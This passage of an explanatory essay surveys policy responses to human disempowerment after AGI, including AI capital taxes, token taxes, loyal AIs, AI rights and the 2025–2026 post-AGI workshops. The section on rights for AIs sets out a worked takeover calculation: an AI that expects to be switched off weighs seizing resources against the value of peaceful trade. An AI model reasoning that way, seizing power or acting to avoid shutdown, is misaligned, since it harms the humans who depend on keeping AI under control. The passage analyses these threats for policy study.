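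Suppose AI capital is worth $100 trillion and would grow by 20 per cent a year without the tax. A 4 per cent tax raises $4 trillion in the first year, or about $490 for each person in the world. If the capital grows by 16 per cent a year after tax, the payment passes $12,000 after about 22 years, which is a long wait for anyone who lost their job in the first year.

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, which sellers would add to the price. It could start before AI owned much capital, and it would raise more revenue as companies replaced staff with models. But a company that ran its own model might avoid the surcharge unless the law also covered internal use.

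Kulveit and colleagues' main worry about redistribution is political dependence rather than cost. Governments that live on taxes from working citizens depend on those citizens. If citizens live on payments from the government instead, they depend on the government, which could threaten to cut off its critics. Redistribution would solve the economic problem but make the political one more serious. Giving people shares of their own would reduce this danger, as long as the government could not confiscate them.

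### AI that defends its owners

If everyone had a capable AI that was loyal to them, it could manage their savings, explain new laws and warn them when a policy would weaken their position. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that loyalty would be enough, because society as a whole can drift away from what people want even when each AI does what its owner asks. For example, human work could disappear if companies' AIs advised replacing staff and workers' AIs advised taking the redundancy money.

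Loyal AIs could also help people act together, for example by organising a joint refusal to accept the redundancies. This would work best while the company still needed its workers and the government still needed their votes. It would work less well if each citizen had one agent and the government had millions.

AI systems might instead protect people because they care about them. At the 2025 workshop, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed aiming for healthy relationships between very unequal parties, like those between parents and children. Good parents feed their children out of care, not in exchange for work or out of fear. AIs with this attitude would undermine the fourth premise, since they would serve people without needing them. But developers would have to know how to produce it, and it would have to survive competition with AIs that lacked it.

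### Rights for AIs as a basis for trade

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars who proposed the A-corp, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that humans face a prisoner's dilemma with AIs that don't care about them, in which each side has a reason to disable the other first. To keep the peace, they would give these AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then profit from trade year after year, and would lose that income if they fought.

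Suppose an AI could try to seize resources worth 100, with a 60 per cent chance of success and nothing if it fails, so that the attempt is worth 60 to it on average. If it has no rights and expects humans to switch it off, it has little to lose by trying. If trade with humans earns it 5 a year for 20 years, peace is worth 100, so it does better to keep trading.

Trade has the same weakness as wages. If human goods and services are eventually worth only 1 a year to the AI, peace is worth 20 and the attempt is still worth 60. Trade therefore works better as a reason for peace while AIs need people for some things than when they need them for nothing. An AI that profits from peace with other AIs might still hesitate to start a war, but not because of its trade with humans.

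Giving AIs rights is meant to keep humans' loss of influence peaceful, but it could also speed up that loss. AIs that own what they earn can save and reinvest it, like the funds that overtake human owners in the earlier example. Taxes on AI property would slow this but also give the AIs less reason to prefer peace.

### Can good values compete?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opened the 2025 workshop with a talk called "Can Goodness Compete?". He asked whether anyone could compete with "locusts", agents that want only to turn all resources into more of themselves. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, records two disadvantages from the talk that an agent with good values might face. Making an AI safe may take longer and cost more, and the agent's values may rule out profitable actions, such as breaking a promise.

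Good values need not slow an agent's growth much. An agent that wants to help people in a thousand years can invest as heavily as any locust now and do its good works later. An economy that had spread across the solar system would also lose almost nothing by leaving Earth to humanity, since the planet receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The harder period comes before that, while all the factories are still on Earth and compete with people for land and power. Locusts that gained a decisive lead in those years could prevent the good works altogether, perhaps permanently.

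According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and his colleagues held the workshop to address such questions. Afterwards, the organisers said they had heard no especially plausible account of how the world could go on respecting human interests after AGI. The best plan still seemed to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights held. After the December workshop they still had no good answers, but they thought participants were beginning to agree on useful ways to approach the problem.

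The organisers of the third workshop, in May 2026, put politics first on the agenda. They made the question more precise, without answering it, when they asked how political systems could adapt to a world that no longer needed humans, and whether any equilibrium would preserve human values that don't help anyone compete.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven economic policies by the welfare and democratic power they would give people, how well they would hold up in different scenarios, and how feasible they are. Judging power separately from welfare matters because a policy could make people comfortable and still leave them with no say. The essay appears on a Google DeepMind platform whose pieces do not represent Google's official view (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

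In *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, a team of AI agents assessed 24 policy measures under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human work. The paper recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, which pays people more the less they earn. Someone with no income might get $12,000 a year and lose 50 cents of it for each dollar earned, so a person earning $10,000 would get $7,000 and one earning $24,000 would get nothing. The scheme costs little while most people have good jobs, and spending rises automatically if they lose those jobs. If nobody had a job, it would cost as much as a basic income.

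A negative income tax still requires a government willing to keep paying it. Discussion after the December workshop turned to when to set up such payments. A scheme adopted now has to survive an upheaval nobody can foresee in detail, but if people wait until AI has produced the wealth, those who need the payments may no longer have the leverage to demand them.
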